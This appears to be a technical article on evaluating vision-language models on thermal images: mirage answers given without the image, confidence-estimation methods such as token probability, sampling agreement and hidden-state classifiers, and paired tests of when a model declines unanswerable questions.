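If a model gives the same reading without the image, the reading probably didn't depend much on the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories and sent them without any image to leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They call an answer a "mirage" if it describes the image without expressing uncertainty or mentioning that the image is missing. GPT-5 judged the answers.

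On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, Gemini 3 Pro answered that the image contained 98 people. The study therefore measured the models' lack of doubt directly, which the thermal benchmarks don't do. Its questions covered X-rays, MRI scans, satellite views and other types of image, but it doesn't list thermal imaging among its fields.

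When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models' mirage rates rose to 90–100%. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces than through an API, but adding the phrase "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On yes/no questions, a model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. Clearer evidence comes from the raw scores on a microscopy benchmark with up to five options per question, where GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 44% without them, about twice the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

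Part of the explanation is that models can infer answers from the text of the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading VLMs and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had an advantage because it had learned the habits of that benchmark's question writers. The result shows that the questions contain usable clues, but not that the other models relied on the same ones.

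GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was removed without notice. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model works differently when it answers as if an image were present, although the instruction may have changed its reasoning in other ways. This is a reason for testers to remove the image without mentioning it in the prompt.

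Asadi and colleagues suggest that mirages occur because models learn to take the shortest route to the right answer, often without using the image. This fits the proof about the training loss, but they present it as a hypothesis and say that their account of the mechanism remains inferential. The study was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when Live Science covered it in *AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*.

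In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models for the mechanism behind mirages. They propose that a model can produce a mirage either by answering from the wording alone or by forming an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They labelled an answer mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same answer without the image. They then trained simple classifiers to predict this label from the model's internal activity while the image was present.

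On radiology questions, linear classifiers were right 72–75% of the time on balanced pairs, where chance is 50%. Ben-Levi and colleagues found the signal in the language model, but not in the image encoder or the projector that connects the encoder to the language model. They leave a causal test of the two routes to future work. Their labels are also imperfect, because a model that reads an image correctly still gets the mirage-like label if it would have guessed the same answer without the image.

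The same ambiguity affects a thermal test. If a forehead is at 36.5 °C and a model answers 36.5 °C both with and without the thermal image, nobody can tell whether it read the image. The test works best on images of things at unusual temperatures, such as a chilled hand or an overheated bearing, because the obvious guess is then wrong. Even then, a change in the answer shows only that the model used something in the image, which could be the outline of the hand.

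### Swapping the image

A tester can also pair the question with the wrong picture. Ahmed and colleagues asked 1,000 questions in three such conditions: with a blank image, an image of a similar kind, and an image from an unrelated domain. Before any retraining, the ten models answered as if they had valid evidence in 45–88% of cases, depending on the model. An AI judge classified the answers, and the researchers checked it against 420 human labels. With thermal images, a tester could ask about a person's forehead and show a thermal image of an empty room.

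Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Heat*, made a subtler swap on infrared images. They gave 11 models the 680 questions of IF-Bench, first with the infrared image and then, as in Zhang and colleagues' side experiment, with only an artificial colour picture generated from it. Each model had to give an answer, an explanation, a list of evidence and a statement of its uncertainty. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the explanations in three ways:

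- A thermal-grounding score from 0 to 3 rates how far the explanation uses valid infrared evidence, such as a contrast in heat between an object and its background.
- An evidence score from 0 to 3 rates whether the explanation names an object, its place in the image and a thermal cue.
- A flag marks explanations that use colour or texture to support a conclusion about heat.

An explanation counts as grounded if its evidence score is at least 2 and it has no flag. For questions specifically about heat, the thermal-grounding score must also be at least 2.

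With the infrared image, an average of 36.9% of each model's correct answers lacked a grounded explanation. Pooling the correct answers from all 11 models gives a lower figure, about 33%, because the weaker models have higher rates but fewer correct answers. The average describes neither closed nor open models well, since the rate averaged about 10% for the five closed models and about 60% for the six open ones, which have between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The rate was 4% for GPT-5.5 and 88% for the 1-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.

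In one example from a related test, a small InternVL model correctly chose the nose as the coldest part of a face. Its explanation, that cold areas look darker because infrared light penetrates the skin more there, was physically wrong.

An ungrounded explanation can still be sound, because shape and layout are often good evidence. A viewer can recognise a street from the outlines of cars and buildings, which are visible in the infrared image. The rate of ungrounded explanations was highest, at 49%, on questions about the type of scene, which models answered correctly 92% of the time. The evidence score requires a thermal cue even on these questions, so it can penalise a sound answer. If any of the benchmark's images are near-infrared, reflected light would also be valid evidence in them.

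The rates were much lower on the two groups of questions that do require information about heat, at 13% for identifying thermal patterns and 16% for explaining them. These are better estimates of how often a model answers a question about heat correctly but gives a poor reason. Wrong answers are the bigger problem for identifying patterns, at 38% of those questions.

All of these scores depend on the judges. Huang and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with human ratings on 48 answers and found good agreement, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.80 and 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But 48 is a small sample of the study's more than 37,000 answers, and both judges were among the 11 models tested. The judges also rate only what an explanation cites, so they could miss a model that chose its answer from an object's shape and then wrote a convincing sentence about the object's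 warmth.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the infrared image with the artificial colour picture, the average thermal-grounding score fell from 1.441 to 0.752, but average accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.0%. So models can answer most of these questions without the original infrared image. The drop in grounding is harder to interpret, because citing colours is reasonable when a model is given only a colour picture.

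The stricter measure, the average share of correct answers with grounded explanations, instead rose slightly, from 63.1% to 66.1%. The share fell for all five closed models and rose for all six open ones. The claim that the swap weakens grounding therefore holds across all the models on the 0–3 score, but only for the closed models on the stricter measure.

The more accurate models also lost more points of thermal grounding, with a correlation of −0.90 between accuracy and the change in score. Huang and colleagues warn against a causal reading. Accurate models started with higher scores and so could lose more points. The least accurate model's score fell from 0.60 to 0.31 and GPT-5.5's fell from 2.16 to 1.08, so each lost about half. Among the open models, the correlation weakens to −0.74, and it disappears when the models receive the infrared image alongside the colour picture.

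Huang and colleagues also report that uncertainty did not rise meaningfully after the swap, but they give no figure for it. Average accuracy fell by only 1.6 percentage points, and a calibrated model's confidence should fall by the same small amount, so this result is not evidence of overconfidence on average. But accuracy fell by about 4.5 points for the closed models and rose by about one point for the open ones. If the closed models stayed as confident as before, they shifted about 4.5 points toward overconfidence. A written statement of uncertainty is too coarse to reveal a change of that size, so a tester would need a numerical confidence for each answer.

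## Getting a confidence figure from the model

A VLM doesn't normally give a confidence figure with its answer, so a tester has to extract one. Some methods need only the text of the reply, others need the model's internal probabilities, and several run the model many times for each question. Different methods can give quite different figures for the same answer.

Suppose a thermal image shows a pump on the left and a motor on the right, and a user asks, "Which machine is hotter?" The motor's painted housing is at 45 °C. The pump's housing is at 80 °C, but because it is polished metal in a room at 20 °C, it looks like a surface at 28 °C. The correct answer is "left", but a model that goes by brightness will answer "right". The confidence figures for this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

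### The probability of the chosen answer

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or word fragment) a probability as it writes a reply. If the tester tells the model to reply only "left" or "right", the tester can calculate a confidence figure from the probabilities of those two words. For example, if the model gives "right" 0.90 and "left" 0.08, and the other 0.02 goes to words that don't answer the question, its confidence in "right" is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.08), or 92%.

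Using the model's probabilities takes almost no extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. A tester can always see them with an open model, but access to a closed model's probabilities depends on the provider.

Longer answers are harder to score. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73, and a long answer looks less certain than a short one. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer. Testers can average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them, or avoid the problem by asking for a single word or option letter.

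A variant is to show the model its own answer and ask whether that answer is correct. If "yes" then has a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20), or 75%. This takes one more short run of the model. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) call the result "self-reported confidence", although the model never states a number.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared average token probability with a percentage stated by the model on ordinary photographs. The test used 100 pictures of food with four possible labels each, first clean and then degraded in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkening, at three strengths. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

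The stated confidence of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model hardly changed, averaging between 87% and 90% in every condition. On the clean photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, while token probability had an AUROC of 0.92. But the model got 99% of those photographs right, so both AUROC figures depend on about one wrong answer. The comparison is more informative under the strongest glare, where the model gave about 13 wrong answers and the AUROC was 0.91 for token probability and 0.69 for stated confidence.

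In the darkest photographs, accuracy fell to 22%, while the average stated confidence was still 87%. Token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.68. This was the only condition in which the model was usually wrong, and neither measure was much help in spotting its errors.

The follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), found that not every model fails this way. The token probabilities of a larger Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, did fall on dark photographs. At a confidence threshold that let the model answer 90% of the clean photographs, it answered only 39% of the darkest ones, and got those right. Compressing the smaller model's weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, reduced accuracy by less than two points but lowered the average AUROC of token probability from 0.95 to 0.80. A tester should therefore measure confidence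 on the compressed version that users will run.

The follow-up also reports 60% accuracy for the smaller model on the darkest photographs, where the earlier paper reported 22% with the same dataset and darkening settings. Some other difference in the set-up evidently has a large effect, so these figures are best treated as rough.

### A stated percentage

The simplest method is to ask the model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. This can be used with any model that returns text, and it adds only a few tokens. For the two machines, the reply might be "right, 95%". Some models don't reliably give a number. SmolVLM, the other model in Ferdous's first study, gave a usable one in only one of five trial attempts.

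If token probabilities are available, the tester can get a finer confidence figure. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 10, then average the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A model that gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "7" a probability of 0.4 has an expected confidence of 8.2 out of 10, or 82%.

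*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the confidence percentages that a wide range of models stated on visual questions, none of them about thermal images. The paper sorts the models into three types. Instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests, text reasoning models work through a problem in words, and visual reasoning models also use the image as they reason. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. MMMU-Pro covers university-level subjects and MathVision covers mathematics.

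| Model | Type | MMMU-Pro accuracy | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy | MathVision ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Visual reasoning | 73.7% | 0.047 | 56.0% | 0.111 |
| o4-mini | Visual reasoning | 68.7% | 0.174 | 52.4% | 0.327 |
| o1 | Text reasoning | 70.4% | 0.245 | 51.0% | 0.447 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Text reasoning | 45.2% | 0.433 | 30.5% | 0.598 |
| GPT-4.1 | Instruction-tuned | 65.0% | 0.321 | 43.0% | 0.535 |
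| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Instruction-tuned | 53.8% | 0.392 | 40.8% | 0.580 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 38.7% | 0.492 | 28.3% | 0.612 |

When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Xuan and colleagues' calibration curves show overconfidence at most levels, so GPT-4.1 must have been about 96% confident on average in its MathVision answers, and 43% of them were right.

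The visual reasoning models were better calibrated, and higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference. On MMMU-Pro, o3 was only about three points more accurate than o1, but its ECE was a fifth of o1's. However, the category contains only two models, o3 and o4-mini, both closed and made by OpenAI. On another mathematics benchmark, MathVista, o4-mini had an ECE of 0.388, not far below the 0.418 of the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't examine why o3 and o4-mini do better, because OpenAI hasn't published how the models work.

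In another test from the same study, more relevant to unfamiliar images, Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problems either as pictures or as text. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-VL 72B had an ECE of 0.008 with text and 0.353 with pictures, where its stated confidence was far too high. Across all the problems, however, o3 was slightly better calibrated with pictures. A model that overrates its reading of a diagram may well overrate its reading of a thermal image, but the study didn't test that.

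Changing how the prompt asks for confidence can help a little. In Xuan and colleagues' two-stage prompt, the model first describes the image and states how confident it is in the description, then takes that confidence into account when answering the question. For the two machines, the model might note in the first stage that the pump's housing looks like bare metal. The prompt lowered the ECE of Qwen2.5-VL 72B from 0.431 to 0.365 on the picture problems. Accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, so about half of the improvement probably came from better answers rather than lower confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) compares six ways of asking for confidence and finds that high confidence in wrong answers persists, so changing the prompt alone doesn't solve the problem.

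Yang and colleagues used mathematics problems to test whether the confidence stated by the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL depends on the model's own reasoning. In about 40% of cases, replacing the model's description of the image with a different one left its confidence almost unchanged. They also measured its confidence just before and just after it wrote something like "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of these cases, the confidence changed by no more than two percentage points, and it did not generally tend to fall.

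They ran the same tests on a version of the model trained with *VL-Calibration* (2026), which teaches a model to rate its confidence in what it sees separately from its confidence in its reasoning. After this training, replacing the image description left the confidence almost unchanged in 82–90% of cases. A model's stated confidence can therefore match its average accuracy without depending on how well it read the particular image.

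### Agreement across repeated answers

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The tester asks the question several times, say ten, and uses the share of answers that agree with the most common one as the confidence figure. The sampling temperature has to be above zero or the answers will hardly vary. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten answers take about ten times as much compute as one.

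Repetition adds little for a one-word answer without reasoning. If the model gives "right" a probability of 92%, about nine of ten runs will return "right", which is only a rough estimate of a number that one run gives exactly. Agreement is more informative when the model reasons first, because the reasoning can differ between runs. It might compare brightness in one run and mention the metal housing in another. If seven of the ten runs end with "right", two with "left" and one with "the image doesn't show this", the agreement is 70%.

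With free-text answers, someone has to decide which ones agree. "The motor", "the right-hand machine" and "the one on the right" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which *CUSP* (2026) credits to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), deals with this by grouping answers by meaning, usually with a second language model. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the groups, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

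For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy H is about 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 if all ten differed. Unlike the agreement figure, entropy depends on how the minority answers are spread. A tester can use it to rank answers from more to less certain, but can't compare it directly with accuracy because it isn't a probability.

Both figures measure how stable the answer is, and a model can be consistently wrong. *Calibrating Uncertainty Quantification of Multi-Modal LLMs using Grounding* (2025) adds a check for this by using a second model to look for the answer in the image and treating a failure to find it as evidence against the answer. This would help if a model invented an object, but it would help less with the two machines, because the motor is in the image whether or not it is the hotter one.

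*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) provides some evidence about repeated answers on thermal images. The study tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on short thermal clips of staged falls, for a monitoring device that Junca and Junca's company is developing. It measured accuracy and repeatability, not confidence. In the laboratory recordings, the model recognised 67% of the falls and raised no false alarm in 499 clips without a fall. Identical requests sent with the sampling temperature at zero produced answers that disagreed on only 4% of clips.

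If the repeated clips were typical, the model must have given the same wrong answer every time for most of the falls it missed, because it missed far more than 4% of the clips. Repetition would have flagged few of these errors. A higher sampling temperature might have produced more disagreement. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect. When Junca and Junca removed a sentence telling the model not to count people who go out of view, the share of falls it recognised rose from 69% to 83% for the people set aside for testing. Running the same prompt ten times would not reveal that the answer depends on that sentence.

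### When the samples agree because the image features are too sure

*Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model can repeat the same wrong answer. The model randomly samples tokens only after it has processed the image. If its internal representation of the image already strongly favors one answer, sampling can't produce another. In the paper's example, the picture shows a bag, and the model answers "pouch" every time.

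One test used questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly about deliberately misleading pictures. The model's internal representation of each image patch was converted into probabilities over words. Low entropy in those probabilities meant high confidence in what the image showed. When entropy was low, the model's repeated answers mostly agreed, even though they were wrong. The answers varied more when entropy was higher.

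Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy, varies the image as well as the choice of tokens:

1. Make ten copies of the image and add slight random noise to each.
2. Ask the same question once about each copy, with a sampling temperature of 1.
3. Group the answers by meaning and choose a typical answer for each group.
4. Add up the differences in meaning between the typical answers, weighted by the size of their groups.

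The uncertainty is the sum of w_j × w_k × d(j, k) over all ordered pairs of different groups, where w_j is group j's share of the answers and d(j, k) is the difference in meaning between the typical answers of groups j and k. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with every difference set to 1, the uncertainty is 0.46. If all the answers agree, it is 0.

The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL. The first benchmark needs general knowledge about ordinary pictures, and the other two contain pictures designed to mislead the model.

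| Method | A-OKVQA | ViLP | VLMs are Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.635 | 0.521 | 0.722 |
| Average token entropy | 0.625 | 0.507 | 0.537 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.702 | 0.535 | 0.728 |
| Visual Semantic Entropy | 0.783 | 0.650 | 0.826 |

Most of the gain on A-OKVQA came from the noise, which raised the AUROC from 0.702 to 0.761 when added to ordinary semantic entropy. On ViLP, where the pictures contradict what the question suggests, no method did well, and for another model, Gemma 3, the new method barely beat semantic entropy (0.665 against 0.660). Token-based figures did much worse here than in Ferdous's tests, perhaps because the models wrote free answers instead of choosing one of four labels.

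The method takes eleven runs per question, counting the original answer. It needs only text output, so it also works with closed models. Ta and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks, none of them thermal. The noise they add has a standard deviation of 20, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On a thermal image, that corresponds to about 1.6 °C if the image spans 20–40 °C, but almost 8 °C if it spans 20–120 °C. In a false-colour image, noise can also produce colours that aren't in the palette. It would make more sense to add the noise to the temperature values and then apply the palette.

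Adding noise to a picture can show that a model's answer depends on small details, but it can't add missing information. The pump would still look much cooler than the motor in all ten noisy copies.

### A classifier on the model's internal state

With an open model, the tester can also save the lists of numbers that its layers compute just before it answers. These are called hidden states. The tester collects them for several hundred questions with known answers, marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and trains a simple classifier to predict the mark from the numbers. For a new question, the classifier's output is the confidence. After training this costs only one run of the model per question, but it requires labelled images and full access to the model. (Ferdous calls token probability "internal confidence", but it is a different method.)

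Ben-Levi and colleagues' classifiers for mirages show that a model's internal activity can carry useful information, but the classifiers didn't predict whether an answer was right.

For the two machines, the classifier's confidence figure depends on its training examples and their labels. If the examples include shiny machines that the model misjudged, the classifier might learn to give a low figure, say 40%, when the hidden states indicate bare metal. It can't learn this if all the examples are photographs. If the labels come from the camera's readings, as in ThermEval, "right" counts as the correct answer for the pump and the motor.

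### What reasoning does to these figures

Welch and colleagues tested how writing out reasoning before answering affects the confidence figures of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They used four sets of visual questions, none of them thermal. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 if the confidence figures rank every right answer above every wrong one and 0 if the ranking is random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, first without reasoning and then with it.

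| Measure | Pet breeds | General knowledge (OK-VQA) | Mathematics (MathVista) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single answer | 79.3% → 76.2% | 55.9% → 52.1% | 63.6% → 70.4% |
| Answer probability | 0.710 → 0.231 | 0.525 → 0.241 | 0.432 → 0.219 |
| Yes/no self-check | 0.709 → 0.314 | 0.465 → 0.441 | 0.473 → 0.557 |
| Agreement of ten answers | 0.525 → 0.264 | 0.436 → 0.478 | 0.345 → 0.684 |

Answer probability became a worse guide to correctness on all three sets, even in mathematics, where the answers improved. Welch and colleagues attribute this to "implicit answer conditioning". Suppose the model writes, "The machine on the right is brighter, and brighter areas are hotter, so the right one is hotter." The answer "right" might then have a probability of 99%, but this shows only that it fits the reasoning. The probability would be just as high if the reasoning were wrong.

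The laws of probability show what is missing. The overall probability of an answer is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that the model might write:

P(answer given image) = sum of P(reasoning given image) × P(answer given image and reasoning)

A probability read after one line of reasoning measures only how likely the answer is given that reasoning. If seven in ten lines of reasoning lead to the answer "right", the model can give its answer a probability of 99% each time, even though the overall probability of "right" is about 70%. Repeated sampling estimates the overall probability, which is why agreement between samples is a more reliable measure of confidence.

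Welch and colleagues tested their explanation on about 3,900 OK-VQA questions where the model had mentioned its answer in its reasoning. They hid those mentions and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model reached without reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Confidence tended to be lower when the reasoning was longer, so length doesn't explain the inflation.

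They recommend agreement as the robust choice for models that reason. But in their own results on pet breeds, the ratio for agreement fell with reasoning in all four models that they tested both ways. Telling pet breeds apart is mainly a visual task, as is comparing two machines in a thermal image. For such questions, it may be better to have the model answer directly and use the probability of its answer.

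These results do not necessarily contradict Xuan and colleagues, who found the best calibration among models that reason with images, because the two studies mostly measured different things. Xuan and colleagues scored stated percentages by ECE, while Welch and colleagues mainly scored how well confidence ranks the answers. Xuan and colleagues also prompted every model to reason, so their table compares different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. Their visual reasoning models were o3 and o4-mini, while Welch and colleagues studied open models that reason in text.

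The studies largely agree on the two benchmarks they share, MathVista and a version of MMMU-Pro. The yes/no self-check is Welch and colleagues' closest measure to a stated percentage. Reasoning lowered its ECE for all four models on both benchmarks, for example from 0.326 to 0.233 for Qwen3-VL 8B on MathVista. On OK-VQA, which Xuan and colleagues didn't use, reasoning raised the ECE for all four models.

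A separate version of Qwen3-VL 8B, trained to reason, fits both findings. On MathVista, its self-check gave confidence that was closer to its accuracy on average than that of the standard version answering directly (ECE of 0.194 against 0.326), but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (prediction rejection ratio of 0.291 against 0.473). Neither study isolates the effect of reasoning with images, so it remains unclear why o3 was so well calibrated.

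### Choosing a method

Xuan, Welch, Ta, Ferdous and their colleagues tested these methods on photographs, diagrams and text, not on thermal or infrared images. A brief search in October 2026 found no study that measured a VLM's calibration on thermal images, though one may exist. The choice of method is therefore based on how the methods perform on other kinds of input.

For a closed model that returns only text, agreement across about ten answers is the best-supported option. If the temperature data are available, the tester can add a little noise to them before rendering each copy of the image. The tester can also mirror half of the copies to detect a model that always says "left", since a model that reads the image should switch between "left" and "right". Asking for a percentage as well takes almost no extra work, but the tester shouldn't rely on it before comparing it with the model's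 accuracy on thermal images. If the provider returns token probabilities, they are useful mainly when the model can answer without reasoning first.

For an open model, the probability of a one-word answer given without reasoning is the natural starting point. It takes little compute, and it ranked answers better than agreement did on pet breeds. If reasoning makes the thermal readings clearly more accurate, the tester should let the model reason and switch to agreement. A classifier on hidden states is worth trying once the tester has several hundred labelled thermal images, with some kept aside to test it. The tester can also use these images to find out which of the other methods works best for their camera and questions.

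## Testing whether the model declines when the image cannot settle the question

Testers measure calibration on questions with known answers, but users also ask questions that the image can't answer, such as how hot a bare metal pipe really is. The right response to those is to abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying that the image doesn't settle the question. The thermal and infrared benchmarks by Shrivastava et al., Moshtaghi et al. and Zhang et al. do not test for this. A search in October 2026 found no abstention test on thermal images, so a tester will probably have to build one.

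### Pairing the questions

A useful test pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable one that is as similar as possible. This distinguishes a model that detects missing information from one that declines both questions out of general caution or answers both. Each of the four pairs below uses the same question with two different images.

| Question | Image that can't answer it | Image that can |
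|---|---|---|
| What colour is the jacket? | Thermal image | Photograph of the same person |
| How warm is the mug, in °C? | Thermal image without a colour bar | The same image with its colour bar |
| Is anyone in the room behind the window? | Thermal image, window closed | Thermal image, window open |
| How hot is the metal pipe, in °C? | Bare pipe, with a colour bar | The same pipe with a strip of tape of known emissivity |

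The tester has to check the physics of each pair, because a stray clue can make the "unanswerable" question answerable.

The jacket question works because dye usually has little effect on how fabric emits long-wave infrared, so a red and a blue jacket at the same temperature look alike. But in sunlight a dark jacket warms up more than a pale one, so indoor images are safer. False-colour images are also worth including, because if the palette shows the jacket as orange and the model answers "orange", it has mistaken the palette's colour for the fabric's.

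A tester who removes the temperature scale from an image must also remove any temperature the camera prints in a corner. Two objects of known temperature, such as a face and a pan of boiling water, would also reveal a linear grey scale, because it has only two unknown limits, but one such object wouldn't be enough. Shrivastava and colleagues added the colour bars to their images with a program, so a tester can render the same images with and without them.

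A closed glass window blocks long-wave infrared, so the camera records the warmth of the glass and a faint reflection of whatever is in front of the glass, possibly including the person holding the camera. A model that reports someone in the room behind it may be misinterpreting that reflection. Glass lets near-infrared through, and thin plastic film can let long-wave infrared through, so the tester should confirm the camera's band and the window material.

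The colour bar is not enough to determine the temperature of the bare pipe. Like the polished metal described earlier, the pipe could read 28 °C when it is at 80 °C. A shinier pipe, with an emissivity of 0.05, would give the same reading at about 119 °C. The prompt should give the tape's emissivity, and the tape needs time to reach the temperature of the metal. A good reply about the bare pipe might give the 28 °C reading and add that bare metal could be much hotter, which can be more helpful than a refusal.

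### Keeping the label out of the question

A model can also decline for the wrong reason. If the word "colour" appears only in unanswerable questions, the model can score well without looking at the image. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, found such cues in existing benchmarks of ordinary pictures. They trained a small classifier on a VLM's internal representation of the question alone, and it predicted with 90% accuracy which questions in the MM-UPD benchmark were unanswerable. In part of another benchmark, TUBench, whether a question was answerable could be predicted from the image alone with more than 99% accuracy, because the benchmark's makers had created unanswerable questions by blanking out table cells.

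*Dr. No* (2026) lists the three kinds of unanswerable question in MM-UPD: the correct option is missing, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the image. A question about a thermal image can be unanswerable even when the question and options seem to fit the image. For example, a model may be asked the colour of a jacket that is visible in the image, but the image doesn't show its colour.

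To prevent leaks, the tester can pair every question with an image that settles it and one that doesn't, and every image with an answerable question and an unanswerable one. The thermal image of the jacket would then also have an answerable question, such as whether the sleeve is warmer than the face. A good final step is He and Chen's check, which trains one classifier on the questions alone and another on the images alone. If either predicts answerability clearly better than chance, the tester should revise the set. On He and Chen's own benchmark, both classifiers were right about 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

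### Prompts and replies

The wording of the prompt can change the result more than the choice of model. He and Chen tested 11 models on 300 questions about photographs, half of them unanswerable. Given only the image and the question, the eight open models declined 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed ones declined 16.3%. When the prompt asked whether the question was answerable, those figures rose to 78.0% and 94.9%. But the open models then also rejected about 23% of the answerable questions, and the closed ones rejected about 32%.

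A tester should run each pair at least twice, once with the plain question and once with an added sentence that permits the model to decline. The plain version shows what an ordinary user will get. Neither version should demand a one-word answer. The tester should also check that any ready-made prompt suits thermal images. The detailed prompt in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a study of robots answering questions about their surroundings, tells the model not to assume an object's temperature. That is sensible for photographs, but on a thermal image it could make the model decline questions it should answer.

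The tester also needs a rule for what counts as declining. In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) had three language models classify each reply and took the majority verdict. A reply that hedged but still committed to an answer counted as an answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) counts a reasoning model's reply as an abstention only if the last line contains a phrase declining to answer, and it puts replies that ran out of space in a separate category.

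Models sometimes refuse to answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence in the image. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested VLMs on unanswerable questions about pictures, and PaliGemma replied 245 times that it was not trained to answer the question. Such a reply may count as declining, but it doesn't show that the model detected what was missing.

### Scoring both errors

The test needs at least two error rates, one for answering when the model should decline and one for declining when it could answer. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, Wang and Nalisnick (2025) gave six models 1,000 images of electrocardiograms (ECGs) and 500 images of random lines, and asked for "normal", "abnormal" or "unknown". GPT-4o-mini made no errors of the first kind on the random lines, answering "unknown" for all 500 images. But these were only 36% of its "unknown" answers, so it must also have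 answered "unknown" for about 890 of the 1,000 ECGs.

Pramono and colleagues combine the two error rates with accuracy in a single score, which they call the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score:

score = accuracy × max(0, D − F)

The score is accuracy × (D − F), where accuracy is the share of answerable questions the model gets right, D is the share of unanswerable questions it declines, and F is the share of answerable questions it declines. If a model answers 70% of the answerable questions correctly and declines 5% of them and 40% of the unanswerable ones, it scores 0.70 × (0.40 − 0.05), or about 0.25. A model that always declines or never declines scores 0. Despite its name, the score doesn't measure calibration, because it uses no confidence figures.

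For each type of pair, the tester should report the three rates as well as the score. With 50 pairs of one type, a decline rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

### When declining pays

The score above measures whether a model recognises missing evidence. It doesn't show how sure the model should be before it answers, because that depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and declining earns 0. If the model is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is

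p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p × (1 + L) − L

This is above 0 only if

p > L / (1 + L)

If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the confidence threshold for answering is 0.5. If a wrong answer loses nine points (L = 9), the threshold is 0.9. Declining may also lose points, for example because someone then has to measure the pipe by hand. If declining loses c points, the threshold falls to (L − c) / (1 + L), which is 0.8 for L = 9 and c = 1.

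The rule works only if the confidence figure is calibrated. Suppose that in a test of 200 thermal questions, a model gives 120 answers at 95% confidence, 78 of them right and 42 wrong. With L = 9, the stated confidence is above the threshold, so the model answers, and its confidence implies an expected total of +60 points. The actual total is 78 − 9 × 42 = −300, while declining all 120 would have scored 0. At 65% accuracy, answering scores better than declining only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 1.9 points.

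Whether a question is "unanswerable" also depends on the threshold. Of the grey patches described earlier, 70% are cool, so "cool" is a reasonable guess if L = 1 but not if L = 9. The same applies to guessing that a jacket is black because many jackets are. A guess on an unanswerable question should therefore count as a failure to decline, even if it is correct.

The rule can also conflict with Pramono and colleagues' score on answerable questions. If a model reads temperatures correctly only 60% of the time and L = 9, it should decline every temperature question under the rule, but doing so would give it a score of 0. The rule may partly justify GPT-4o-mini's rejections of real ECGs, since the prompt also allowed "unknown" for a trace that the model couldn't classify.

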